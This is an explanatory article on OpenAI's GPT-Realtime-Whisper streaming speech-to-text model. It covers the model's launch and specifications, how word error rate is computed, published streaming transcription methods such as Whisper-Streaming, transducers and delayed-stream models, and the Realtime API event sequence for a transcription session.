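# GPT-Realtime-Whisper: OpenAI's Streaming Transcription Model

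## What GPT-Realtime-Whisper is

GPT-Realtime-Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released on 7 May 2026. It transcribes live audio while the speaker is still talking, so a caption or a line of meeting notes can appear before the sentence is over. Software developers build the model into products such as captioning tools and call-centre programs. Other people can use it only through those products, because it isn't an app they can open directly like ChatGPT.

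Developers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request a service from another. The developer's program sends audio to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs, and receives text back. OpenAI charges for this, and free-tier accounts cannot use the model, according to OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-Realtime-Whisper*. Microsoft's *GPT Realtime Whisper* documents how customers of Azure, its cloud service, can use the model there.

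### File transcription and streaming transcription

Suppose a shop manager says into a phone, "Please send fifteen boxes to the office." The sentence lasts about three seconds, and software can turn it into text in two ways.

In file transcription, the phone records the whole sentence and then the application uploads the recording. The model has all three seconds from the start, so it can use the end of the sentence to interpret the beginning. The manager sees no text until the recording has stopped and the upload has finished.

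In streaming transcription, the application sends audio in short chunks as the microphone picks it up. For example, the model might send back "Please send" after a second or so, then "fifteen boxes", then "to the office". Developers call each piece a delta, and the text on the screen so far is the partial transcript. When the speaker stops talking, the application sends a commit, which signals that this stretch of audio is complete, and the model sends the final transcript. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime transcription* gives a shorter example, in which the delta "Hello," precedes the final transcript "Hello, how are you?"

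Producing text early can cause errors. "Fifteen" and "fifty" begin with the same syllable, so a model that writes the number before the word is finished is guessing. Finished recordings don't pose the problem in this form, because the rest of the word is already there.

Transcription is streaming, in the sense that matters for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, when text starts to come back while the audio is still arriving. In *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026), OpenAI warns developers not to confuse this with text that just appears bit by bit. An application can upload a finished recording and receive its transcript in pieces. A live connection is not enough either, because the application may get no text until it commits the audio.

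### The launch of 7 May 2026

OpenAI announced three audio models in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). GPT-Realtime-2 is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and answers in audio without first producing a transcript. It can reason through a request and operate other software during the conversation. GPT-Realtime-Translate translates live speech from more than 70 languages into 13. GPT-Realtime-Whisper is the only one of the three that outputs just text.

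GPT-Realtime-Whisper can also run alongside a speech-to-speech or translation model, a setup Microsoft describes for transcribing speech. For example, a company that runs a voice assistant may want a transcript of what callers say, for its records or for a supervisor to read.

All three models run in the Realtime API, the part of OpenAI's interface that keeps a connection open so that audio and text can flow continuously. Some of the press treated the May launch as the arrival of that interface. Reuters, in *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* (2026), wrote of "the launch of the application programming interface". Two days later, the technology site Notebookcheck reported in *OpenAI launches three new real-time audio API models* that the release took the Realtime API out of beta, its trial stage.

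That report is wrong by more than eight months. OpenAI opened the public beta on 1 October 2024, with *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024). It made the interface generally available on 28 August 2025, with *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025), and its *Changelog* has an entry for the same date. The retirement notices are consistent with this. On 15 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the beta interface, and in an early version of that notice it called the general version "recently released". It first set the withdrawal for 27 February 2026 and later moved it to 12 May 2026, the date now listed in its *Deprecations*. The beta and the general release therefore existed together from August 2025 until May 2026.

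The mistake may have come from the timing, since OpenAI shut down its preview realtime models on 7 May, the day of the launch, and the beta interface five days later. Notebookcheck also credits the launch with image input, phone calling and support for MCP servers (a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools). OpenAI had announced all three in August 2025, so the article probably merges two announcements. The May post contains no claim about leaving beta.

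GPT-Realtime-Whisper was a new model on an interface whose general version developers had been using since the previous summer. Code for the beta interface stopped working within a week of the model's launch, so tutorials from before August 2025 are likely to need changes.

### Basic specifications

The figures below come from the model page as it stood in June 2026.

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
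| Input | Audio and text |
| Output | Text |
| Price | $0.017 per minute of audio |
| Context window | 16,000 tokens |
| Maximum output | 2,000 tokens |
| Knowledge cutoff | 30 September 2024 |
| Not supported | Function calling, structured outputs, fine-tuning |

A token is a small unit of text or audio that a model processes. In text it is usually a short word or part of a longer one, and in audio it is a brief slice of sound. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can consider at once, and the output limit is the maximum number it can write in one response.

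OpenAI has not published how many tokens GPT-Realtime-Whisper uses per minute of speech, but the prices of its first Realtime model allow a rough comparison. In 2024, OpenAI charged $100 per million audio input tokens for that model and equated this to about $0.06 a minute, which works out to about 600 tokens a minute. At that rate, 16,000 tokens would hold a little under 27 minutes of speech. The newer model may well divide audio differently, and OpenAI's model page does not explain how the limits apply to live sessions lasting hours. A developer who plans to caption a full-day conference would need to test this.

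OpenAI charges for GPT-Realtime-Whisper by the duration of the audio, so an hour costs $1.02 no matter how much the speaker says. By contrast, it charges for GPT-Realtime-2 by the token. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Realtime-2 and two new voice API models* (2026) lists the translation model at "a third of a cent per minute" and the transcription model at half that. Both figures are about a tenth of the actual prices, which are 3.4 cents and 1.7 cents per minute.

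For most purposes, GPT-Realtime-Whisper takes audio and returns text, although text is also listed as an input. Many transcription models accept a prompt, a short text in which the developer can list unusual names or technical terms. OpenAI states in its developer guide that GPT-Realtime-Whisper does not support prompts in the generally available Realtime API. A developer can send a language hint, such as "en" for English, but OpenAI does not explain what other use the text input has.

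Several of the other entries limit what a developer can do about errors. The model doesn't support fine-tuning, so a hospital cannot train it further on its own recordings to teach it drug names. Its knowledge cutoff, the date its training material ends, is in the autumn of 2024, so it has probably not seen names coined since then, though it may still spell some of them correctly from their sound. OpenAI offers dated versions of some other models, which let a developer keep using one release while the company updates the model, but this model has only one version name, `gpt-realtime-whisper`.

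OpenAI also caps how much audio each customer can send. In June 2026 the caps ranged from 100 minutes of audio per minute in the lowest paid tier to 1,300 in the highest. A live microphone produces one minute of audio per minute, so the lowest cap allowed about 100 simultaneous live streams. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI replaced those five usage tiers with three.

GPT-Realtime-Whisper is still in service in December 2026. OpenAI had not announced its retirement by November, and the independent tracker endoflife.date listed it as actively supported in *OpenAI API models* late that month. Since 28 July, however, OpenAI has directed the model's users to a successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe.

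### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. To calculate it, testers need a reference, which is a correct transcript of the same audio. They line up the model's transcript with the reference and count three kinds of difference: substitutions (S), where the model wrote a different word; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added one. They then divide the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

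WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take the shop manager's sentence again.

- Reference: please send fifteen boxes to the office
- Transcript: please send fifty boxes to office

The model wrote "fifty" for "fifteen", which is one substitution, and dropped "the", which is one deletion. There are no insertions. The reference has seven words, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 7, or 28.6%.

A lower word error rate is better, and zero means the transcript matches the reference exactly. The rate can exceed 100%, especially for very short utterances, because a model can insert any number of words. If a speaker says only "yes" and the transcript reads "yes thank you", dividing the two inserted words by the one word spoken gives a rate of 200%.

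The formula gives every word the same weight. In the example, leaving out "the" does no harm, while writing "fifty" instead of "fifteen" would get the office 35 boxes too many, yet each error adds 14.3 percentage points. A correct transcript can also be marked wrong because of its formatting. If it reads "15 boxes", a program that compares the words literally will count a substitution unless the testers first put both texts into the same format. Two published error rates are comparable only if the testers used the same recordings and the same formatting rules.

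### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published GPT-Realtime-Whisper's architecture (the design of its network), training data or parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the model, the common measure of its size). *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists these details and the training methods as "Undisclosed" for all three May models.

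GPT-Realtime-Whisper shares part of its name with Whisper, a speech recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, but the name is weak evidence that the two share a design. Notebookcheck describes the new model as an extension of Whisper's technology into streaming, which may be true. OpenAI's launch post introduces it as a new streaming transcription model and does not mention any shared components.

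OpenAI published no performance figures for GPT-Realtime-Whisper in the text of its launch post. It called the model low-latency, meaning that text appears soon after the speech, but gave no latency in milliseconds and no word error rate. It did report that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 15.2% higher than its predecessor on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning over spoken questions. At the time of the launch, BolnaAI, a company that builds voice software for Indian languages, reported word error rates 12.5% lower in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, but according to The Next Web it was using GPT-Realtime-Translate, not GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

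OpenAI's model page rates GPT-Realtime-Whisper "Higher" for performance and "Very fast" for speed. These ratings have no units and no stated test behind them, so developers can't use them to predict whether captions will lag by half a second or three seconds. OpenAI advises developers to try the model on their own audio, languages and vocabulary before moving a working product to it.

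## How speech is transcribed while it is still being spoken

OpenAI has not described how GPT-Realtime-Whisper works internally, but other groups have published their methods for streaming transcription. These methods show what such a model has to do and how much accuracy it gives up for speed. The original Whisper cannot stream by itself, and much of the later work tries to work around this limitation.

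### The original Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Some 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired foreign speech with an English translation. "Weak supervision" means that the researchers took the transcripts largely as they found them and relied mostly on automatic filters to remove bad ones. They threw out transcripts that another speech recogniser had probably written, which they could often spot because the text was all in capitals or had no commas. Training on more data led to far fewer errors. A medium-sized version trained on 3,405 hours had an average word error rate of 30.5% in English, compared with 9.9% for the same version trained on the full dataset.

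A digital recording of the shop manager's sentence, "Please send fifteen boxes to the office," is a long row of numbers, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. Whisper's software first converts the recording to 16,000 numbers per second of audio. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time, or 480,000 numbers.

The software then makes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. It takes a 25-millisecond slice, measures the energy in 80 bands from low to high, then moves forward 10 milliseconds and measures again. Thirty seconds of audio gives 3,000 columns of 80 values each. The "f" in "fifteen" shows up as a smear of energy in the high bands, while a vowel shows up as a few strong stripes lower down.

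Next, a neural network called the encoder turns the spectrogram into a form that makes words easier to pick out. Its first layers merge neighbouring columns, so 3,000 columns become 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. The remaining layers are a Transformer, a type of network that uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between positions. In Whisper's encoder, each position can use information from both earlier and later positions, so the numbers the encoder produces for the first "f" in "fifteen" can reflect the syllables that follow, and even the word "boxes".

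A second Transformer, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time. It begins with a few markers that indicate the language, the task (transcription or translation), and whether to include timestamps. Each new token depends on the encoder's output and the tokens the decoder has already written. After "please send", for example, the decoder favours a word that matches the sound and can follow those two words. The researchers also trained it to use the transcript of the preceding stretch of audio, hoping this would help with unclear sounds. The largest version of Whisper has 1.55 billion parameters.

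### Why Whisper suits recordings

Whisper's window holds 30 seconds of audio, so Radford and colleagues transcribe longer recordings in successive windows, using the timestamps the model predicts to decide where each new window starts. This works because the whole recording already exists and nobody needs the text immediately.

The simplest way to transcribe live speech is to record it in 30-second windows and transcribe each window once it is complete. *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System* (Macháček, Dabre and Bojar, 2023) describes earlier tools that did this. The first word of each window appeared at least 30 seconds late, and a window could end in the middle of a word, which made errors likely where two windows met.

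Cutting the audio into shorter pieces causes a different problem. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so another half second of audio changes the result for all the audio before it, and the software has to recalculate everything. The network was also trained on examples that nearly always included the later sound, so near the end of a short piece it lacks information it was trained to use.

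*Reducing the Offline-Streaming Gap for Unified ASR Transducer with Consistency Regularization* (Andrusenko, Bataev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage this does. The paper, from NVIDIA, compared three models that are not versions of Whisper. One learned only from whole recordings, as Whisper did, another was trained for streaming, and the third was trained to handle both whole recordings and streaming. The latency in the table is the longest wait between a sound's arrival and the model having enough audio to process it, excluding computing time.

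| Average word error rate in English | Whole recording | 2.08 s | 1.12 s | 0.56 s | 0.32 s | 0.16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole recordings | 6.47% | 6.92% | 8.21% | 13.56% | 49.46% | 94.05% |
| Trained for streaming | 7.75% | 8.39% | 8.02% | 8.36% | 9.44% | 9.84% |
| Trained for both | 6.63% | 6.86% | 7.09% | 7.47% | 8.24% | 10.51% |

The model trained on whole recordings still works well with two seconds of latency, but at 0.16 seconds it gets almost every word wrong. At that latency, the error rate of the model trained for streaming is only about two percentage points higher than it is on whole recordings. The researchers trained a third model by running the same audio through the network both whole and as a stream, and penalising it whenever the two outputs differed. This model is nearly as accurate as the first on whole recordings and remains accurate until the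 latency gets very short.

### Why later sound can change an earlier word

Even a model trained for streaming loses some accuracy, and part of that loss would occur with any design because some words can't be identified until later ones are spoken. At the start of a sentence, for example, "their", "there" and "they're" sound alike, so the audio of that word alone can't distinguish them. If the next word is "boxes", the first was "their". If it is "are", the first was "there", and if it is "sending", the first was "they're". If the next word is "late", the sentence could begin with "they're late" or "their late delivery", so the system has to wait for more speech.

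*Streaming Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Delayed Streams Modeling* (Zeghidour, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025), from the French research lab Kyutai, reduces the problem to coin flips. The input is a sequence of flips, each 0 or 1. The correct output at each step is 1 if the current flip differs from the next one and 0 if it matches. A system that has to answer before seeing the next flip will be right half the time on average, however good it is, but one that waits for that flip can be right every time.

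They write the general case as a probability:

P(yₜ | x₁ … xₜ₊τ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the piece of text that belongs to moment t, the x's are the audio received so far, and the earlier y's are the text already written. τ (tau) is the number of extra steps of audio the model receives before writing yₜ. If τ is zero, the model writes at once. If τ is as long as the recording, the formula describes file transcription. For coin flips, a τ of one step removes all uncertainty. Speech has no such cut-off, because a name can stay ambiguous until something later in the conversation makes it clear. A longer delay therefore keeps helping, but usually by less and less.

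A live system can wait for later sound before writing a word, or it can write its best guess immediately. If the guess turns out to be wrong, the system can correct it or leave the error in place. When a live caption is corrected, a viewer might read "Their" and then see it change to "They're".

### Running Whisper again and again

Macháček and colleagues built Whisper-Streaming, a program that runs Whisper without changing the model. The program keeps recent audio in a buffer. Each time more audio arrives, it runs Whisper on the whole buffer and compares the new transcript with the previous one. It then confirms all the words before the first difference. The researchers took this rule, called LocalAgreement, from earlier work on live translation.

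Suppose someone says "They're sending fifteen boxes to the office" and the program runs Whisper once a second. The first three runs might go like this:

| Audio in the buffer | Whisper's transcript | Words newly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Their | none |
| 2 seconds | They're sending fifty | none |
| 3 seconds | They're sending fifteen boxes | They're sending |

The first and second runs have different opening words, so the program shows nothing. The second and third runs both begin "They're sending", so the program shows those two words. It holds back "fifteen" because the second run had "fifty", and "boxes" because it comes after that mismatch. If the fourth run also begins "They're sending fifteen boxes", the program will confirm "fifteen" and "boxes".

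The viewer never sees "Their" or "fifty", but the first word doesn't appear until about three seconds into the sentence. The rule can also confirm a wrong word. If the first two runs had both produced "Their", the program would have confirmed it and kept it, because it ignores later changes to confirmed words. Macháček and colleagues consider this acceptable because such changes seldom affect the meaning much.

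The buffer cannot grow forever because Whisper takes only 30 seconds of audio at a time. Once the program has confirmed the end of a sentence and the start of the next, it deletes the audio of the finished sentence. It also passes the last 200 confirmed words to Whisper as context to keep spelling and style consistent.

The researchers tested the program on five hours of English speeches from the European Parliament, using an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. They measured latency as the time between a speaker saying a word and the program outputting it. When the program waited for at least half a second of new audio before each run, latency averaged 3.27 seconds and the word error rate was 8.5%. When it waited for at least one second, latency averaged 3.62 seconds and the error rate was 8.1%. The paper's text gives 3.3 seconds for the one-second setting, but its results table lists that figure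 under the half-second setting. Whisper's word error rate on the complete recordings was 7.9%, so the loss in accuracy was small.

Much of the delay came from computing. When the researchers simulated an infinitely fast computer, average latency fell by about two thirds at the half-second setting, to 1.02 seconds, and by a little under half at the one-second setting, to 1.91 seconds. The remaining latency is about twice the length of each new piece of audio, as expected when two runs have to agree. Accuracy was worse in this simulation, with a word error rate of 9.7% at the half-second setting. A slow computer probably improves accuracy because more audio builds up while each run is finishing, which gives the next run more to work with.

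Later work keeps the basic idea. *WhisperFlow* (2024) uses the same agreement rule and moves some computation from the GPU to the CPU when the CPU is idle. In its analysis, a word waits for the next run to start and then for at least two runs to finish. *WhisperPipe* (2026) cuts the buffer at the end of the last confirmed word and argues that a fixed rule of two agreeing runs may not suit all recording conditions.

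The main drawback is that Whisper processes the same audio repeatedly. For a ten-second sentence with one run per second, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 10 seconds of audio, for a total of 55 seconds. Shortening the delay makes this worse because it requires more frequent runs. Zeghidour and colleagues found that Whisper-Streaming handled about a hundredth as much audio as their own streaming model on the same kind of graphics processor. They were promoting their own model, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test alone. A company transcribing thousands of live audio streams at once would have a strong reason to want a different method.

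### Encoders that use only past audio

The repeated work is unnecessary if new audio never changes the results for old audio. An encoder with this property is called causal, because the result at each position depends only on current and earlier audio. The software calculates each position once and stores the result.

*Voxtral Realtime* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming transcription model of the same name for 13 languages. It comes from the French company Mistral, which has released it for anyone to download. Like Whisper's encoder, its encoder produces one position for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Each position attends back over at most 750 positions, or 15 seconds, and never forward. This window moves along with the speech, so a session can continue indefinitely without using more and more memory. Mistral trained the encoder from scratch instead of adapting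 one that had learned to use later sound.

Other designs let the encoder use a little of the audio that follows, perhaps a few tenths of a second. The model trained for both jobs in the NVIDIA experiment works this way. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems (2026)* distinguishes true streaming from repeatedly running a file-transcription model on overlapping pieces of audio, because true streaming reuses stored results and limits how much later audio the model can use.

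In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Microsoft researchers Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies on eight sets of English recordings to find the best one for ordinary computers without a graphics processor. NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming, which stores its earlier results, had a word error rate of 7.07% on whole recordings and 7.28% when it received the audio in 0.56-second pieces. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model on whole recordings, at 5.90%, but its error rate rose to 10.45% when the researchers cut the audio into pieces, even though they allowed it a delay of 2.4 seconds. A model's rank on finished recordings is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on live speech.

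The amount of past audio a model stores also affects accuracy. When Banfic and colleagues cut Nemotron's stored history from 5.6 seconds to 1.12 seconds and kept the pieces the same length, its error rate rose from 7.28% to 8.51%.

They also estimate the time that computing adds. If a model processes audio R times faster than people speak, the total delay is roughly the original delay × (1 + 1/R). Nemotron ran 2.46 times faster than speech on their processor, so a delay of 0.56 seconds becomes about 0.79 seconds. The estimate leaves out the time audio and text take to travel over a network, which matters for a service like OpenAI's.

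### Transducers: a word or nothing

Whisper's decoder starts once it has the whole window, but a streaming model must repeatedly determine whether it has received enough sound to write another piece of text. The encoder doesn't do this. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) introduced a design called the transducer, in which "write nothing" is one of the possible outputs. Nemotron and the models in the NVIDIA experiment are transducers.

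A transducer has three parts. The encoder processes the sound. A smaller network, the prediction network, processes the text written so far. A third part combines the two and gives a probability to every possible token and to "nothing", which researchers call the blank. In Graves's version, the encoder gives each option k a score f at time step t, the prediction network gives it a score g after u tokens of text, and the probability is proportional to

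exp(f + g)

An option therefore gets a high probability if it fits both the sound and the preceding text. The simplest way to run a transducer is to take the most likely option at each step. If that option is a token, the model writes it and stays at the same moment in the audio, in case another token belongs there. If it is the blank, the model moves on to the next moment.

For "fifteen", the model might output blanks while the speaker is still saying "fif", then the token "fif", then more blanks, and then "teen". Removing the blanks gives the transcript.

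Training data seldom records when each word should appear, and Graves's method doesn't require it. Suppose the tokens "fif" and "teen" must fit into three time steps. The model outputs one blank to leave each step, so every valid sequence contains the two tokens in order and three blanks, and ends with a blank. There are six such sequences. Training raises the sum of their probabilities, so the model can learn whichever timing works. For real speech the number of sequences is enormous, but Graves showed how to compute the sum efficiently by building it up step by step.

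Graves's own model could not have captioned live speech, because its encoder processed the audio both forwards and backwards and so needed the complete recording. He tested it on recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, not whole words. Later researchers combined his output method with encoders that can process audio as it arrives, and the result became one of the standard designs for streaming transcription.

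A transducer can still output a word too early. When run in the simple way described above, it doesn't revise earlier words, so "their" stays on the screen even if the next word is "sending". Developers reduce such errors by letting the encoder use more of the following audio, which delays the text.

### Text that runs behind the audio

Kyutai's method, delayed streams modelling, makes that wait an explicit part of the model. It processes a stream of audio and a stream of text in parallel, in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step the model takes in the new audio and its own previous output, and produces one token of text. Since people don't say a new word every 80 milliseconds, most of these tokens are padding, which marks steps with no new text. Another special token marks the start of a word, although *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR* (2026) suggests that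 the model may not need it.

The padding serves much the same purpose as a transducer's blank, but the training differs. Training a delayed-streams model requires knowing when each word occurs in the audio. The researchers shift the whole text stream later by a fixed amount, so the model learns to write each word only after it has received a set amount of further sound.

*Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) gives the rule for placing a word in the training text. If a word ends e seconds into the recording, its first token goes at step

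⌈e / 0.08⌉ + τ

where the brackets mean rounding up and τ is the delay in steps. Suppose "fifteen" ends at 1.30 seconds and the delay is six steps, or 480 milliseconds. Dividing 1.30 by 0.08 gives 16.25, which rounds up to 17, and adding 6 gives step 23. That step falls at 1.84 seconds, so the model has received about half a second of sound beyond the end of the word. By then "boxes" has probably begun, and in the earlier example the model would be hearing "sending" before it had to choose between "their" and "they're". The researchers also had to add padding after the last word. Without it, the model learned to stop too soon and dropped words at the end.

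Zeghidour and colleagues trained a single model to transcribe at a range of delays, which users can set. For each training example, they chose a random delay between 0.25 and 4 seconds and gave it to the model as an input. This model did slightly better than models trained separately for single delays, and its actual delay stayed within about 300 milliseconds of the setting, while Whisper-Streaming's delay varied much more.

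With a delay of 2.5 seconds, Kyutai's English model had an average word error rate of 6.4% on short recordings. The large version of Whisper had 7.5% when it received the whole recording and 9.4% when Whisper-Streaming ran it with a similar delay. Kyutai reports that one H100 graphics processor can transcribe 400 live streams at once with its models. It also offers a smaller model with a delay of 500 milliseconds. To shorten the wait at the end of a turn, the server processes the remaining half second of audio at four times normal speed, which takes about 125 milliseconds.

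Mistral built Voxtral Realtime on Kyutai's method. The causal encoder passes its output to a decoder that started out as Ministral 3B, an ordinary text model, and therefore already had a good sense of which words tend to follow others. In training, the delay varied from 80 to 2,400 milliseconds in steps of 80, which gives 30 possible settings. The delay here is the minimum time between the end of a word's sound and the moment when the model may start writing it, without computing or network time. Liu and colleagues report these average error rates:

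| Delay | Short English recordings | FLEURS test, 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 240 ms | 9.95% | 10.80% |
| 480 ms | 8.47% | 8.72% |
| 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.70% |
| 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.73% |
| Whisper, whole recording | 8.39% | 8.23% |

Increasing the delay from 240 to 480 milliseconds lowers the average error rate on FLEURS by about two percentage points, while increasing it from 960 to 2,400 lowers it by only about one. These averages count wrong characters instead of wrong words for Chinese and Japanese. Longer delays help most on difficult audio. On CHiME-4, a set of noisy English recordings, the error rate fell from 18.07% at 240 milliseconds to 12.18% at 2,400, while on clean audiobooks it fell from 2.49% to 1.82%.

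At a delay of about half a second, a 2026 streaming model is about as accurate as Whisper is with the entire recording. But Whisper's design dates from 2022, and file-transcription models have also improved since then. Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, for example, scored 5.90% on FLEURS, better than Voxtral Realtime at any of the delays in the table.

Delays reported by different companies are hard to compare because they aren't all measured from the same point. Kyutai measures from the start of each word, while Mistral measures from the end. If a word takes 400 milliseconds to say, a 500-millisecond delay at Kyutai leaves only 100 milliseconds of sound after the word. Liu and colleagues measured an error rate of 12.26% on short English recordings for Kyutai's model at a 500-millisecond delay, against 8.47% for their own Mistral model at 480 milliseconds. Some of that gap may come from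 the different starting points.

### What OpenAI's documents reveal about the design

OpenAI calls GPT-Realtime-Whisper "natively streaming" and says `whisper-1`, its paid version of the original Whisper, is not natively streaming in the same way. OpenAI does not define the phrase, but Liu and colleagues use it for models trained to stream from the start, as opposed to file-transcription models that run on pieces of audio. If OpenAI means the same thing, GPT-Realtime-Whisper is not the original Whisper running inside a program like Whisper-Streaming. Microsoft says the model processes incoming audio "incrementally", which fits this reading but could describe almost any streaming system.

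The delay setting is a better clue to the model's design. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference page, it "controls how long the model waits before emitting transcription text". OpenAI explains in its developer guide that a higher setting gives the model more audio context before it writes and can lower the word error rate. A delayed text stream would behave this way, and Kyutai and Mistral have both shown that one such model can cover a wide range of delays. Of the published designs, a delayed text stream is perhaps the most natural match.

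Users of Nemotron, a transducer, can also choose a shorter or longer delay without retraining it, with the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Even Whisper-Streaming has a setting for how much new audio to collect before each run. Such a setting shows that a system can wait for more audio, but gives little indication of how it uses the wait.

The developer checklist in OpenAI's guide includes planning for later deltas that correct earlier text. This fits less well with a plain delayed stream or a transducer run in the simple way, because both only add words at the end. Corrections would be easier to explain if the model revises its guesses, or if a second pass over the audio produces the final transcript. But the guide's sample delta contains only new text and has no field to indicate which earlier words it replaces, so the advice may be a general precaution rather than a description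 of this model.

The specifications do not settle the matter either. OpenAI lists a context window, an output limit in tokens and a knowledge cutoff, which would suit a decoder derived from a language model, like Voxtral Realtime's. However, OpenAI uses the same template for its other models, so these entries may reflect the template more than the network. Microsoft's page gives larger limits for the same model, with a context window of 128,000 tokens, eight times OpenAI's figure, and a maximum output of 4,096, about twice OpenAI's.

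Outsiders could learn a little more by timing the deltas. If each word arrived a nearly constant time after it was spoken, that would suggest a delayed text stream. Bursts of words at regular intervals would suggest that the model processes audio in larger pieces. Neither pattern would be proof, because OpenAI's servers and the network could also delay or bunch the text.

The name Whisper is not evidence that GPT-Realtime-Whisper shares the original Whisper's architecture. Kyutai's model was trained on 2.5 million hours of audio that Whisper had transcribed, yet it has neither Whisper's two-way encoder nor its fixed window. GPT-Realtime-Whisper might have been trained on the original Whisper's output, might reuse some of its parts, or might share only a name that developers already know.

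## How an application uses the model, step by step

During a live session, the application and OpenAI's servers exchange short messages called events. Each event is in JSON, a text format for labelled data, and has a type, such as `session.update`. Transcribing the shop manager's sentence, "Please send fifteen boxes to the office," requires fewer than ten types of event.

### Opening the connection

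A server that already receives the audio, perhaps from a telephone system, usually connects through a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open so either side can send data at any time. A web page or phone app that records from a microphone usually connects through WebRTC, the technology browsers use for video calls. SIP, a standard for telephone lines, is another option, but OpenAI's *Realtime and audio* tells developers to confirm that a model supports SIP before using it for transcription.

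With WebRTC, the browser sends the microphone's sound as a continuous track and uses a separate data channel for events. The page also needs a key to use OpenAI's service. Anyone can inspect a web page's code, so the developer's permanent key has to stay on the developer's server. In OpenAI's design, the browser asks that server for a short-lived key. A browser can also open a WebSocket with such a key, but OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebSocket* recommends WebRTC as more robust in most cases.

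An application using a WebSocket connects to `wss://api.openai.com/v1/realtime?intent=transcription`. Many code samples for voice assistants put a model name in the address, but according to OpenAI's current transcription guide, that opens a conversation session, which rejects transcription settings.

### Declaring a transcription session

The application next sends a `session.update` event to tell the server what kind of session it wants:

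```json
{
  "type": "session.update",
  "session": {
    "type": "transcription",
    "audio": { "input": {
      "turn_detection": null,
      "transcription": {
        "language": "en",
        "model": "gpt-realtime-whisper"
      },
      "format": { "rate": 24000, "type": "audio/pcm" }
    } }
  }
}
```

The second `type` limits the output to text, with no spoken replies. `turn_detection` is null because the model cannot use the service's voice activity detection. `transcription` specifies the model and the optional language hint, and can also include the delay setting. `format` describes the audio that will follow. The server answers with `session.updated`, which repeats the settings so the application can check them before anyone speaks.

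### Sending the audio

PCM is uncompressed audio. OpenAI asks for 24,000 measurements of the sound wave a second in a single channel, and each measurement takes two bytes:

24,000 × 2 = 48,000 bytes per second

A 100-millisecond piece is therefore 4,800 bytes. JSON can carry only text, so the application converts each piece to base64, an encoding that writes every three bytes as four characters:

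4,800 ÷ 3 × 4 = 6,400 characters

The application puts those characters in an `input_audio_buffer.append` event and sends ten events a second. The manager's three-second sentence takes 30 events and 144,000 bytes of audio. Encoded as text, one stream needs about half a megabit per second, or about 230 megabytes an hour. An office connection can easily carry one stream, but a server that forwards 100 calls at once must send about 51 megabits per second.

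Developers can choose the size of the pieces of audio. The sample code in Microsoft's *Use the GPT Realtime API for speech and audio* sends 4,800 bytes at a time, while OpenAI uses 9,600 in a sample for the programming language Go. Larger pieces mean fewer messages but more delay, since the application takes 200 milliseconds to fill a 9,600-byte piece before sending it.

The audio's sampling rate must match the rate the application declares. If a microphone records 48,000 measurements a second and the application declares 24,000, the server will process the speech as if it were half as fast and much deeper.

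The server collects the pieces in the input audio buffer. If the manager cancels halfway through, the application can send `input_audio_buffer.clear`, which erases the buffered audio, according to Microsoft's documentation. With WebRTC, the browser's audio track replaces the append events.

### Deltas, the commit and the final transcript

While the manager is speaking, the server sends each delta in an event of the type `conversation.item.input_audio_transcription.delta`.

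When the sentence is over, the application sends `input_audio_buffer.commit`. The server adds the buffered audio to the session's history as an item and replies with `input_audio_buffer.committed`, which gives the item's identifier. The final transcript follows in `conversation.item.input_audio_transcription.completed`. According to OpenAI, this event also reports usage, measured in seconds of audio for a model priced by duration. If transcription fails, the server sends a `failed` event with the same identifier.

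The whole exchange might look like this, with invented times and shortened event names:

| Time | Application sends | Server sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | first `append` | |
| 1.4 s | `append` continues | `delta`: "Please send" |
| 2.3 s | `append` continues | `delta`: " fifteen boxes" |
| 3.1 s | `commit` | `committed`: item_001 |
| 3.4 s | | `delta`: " to the office" |
| 3.6 s | | `completed`: "Please send fifteen boxes to the office." |

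OpenAI's documents conflict on the first half of this table. The June 2026 version of its guide told developers to commit the buffer "when you want transcription to begin", and OpenAI's reference for the `completed` event still has a similar sentence. If GPT-Realtime-Whisper began transcribing only after a commit, the manager would see no text before 3.1 seconds. But the same guide says at the start that deltas arrive as the audio comes in.

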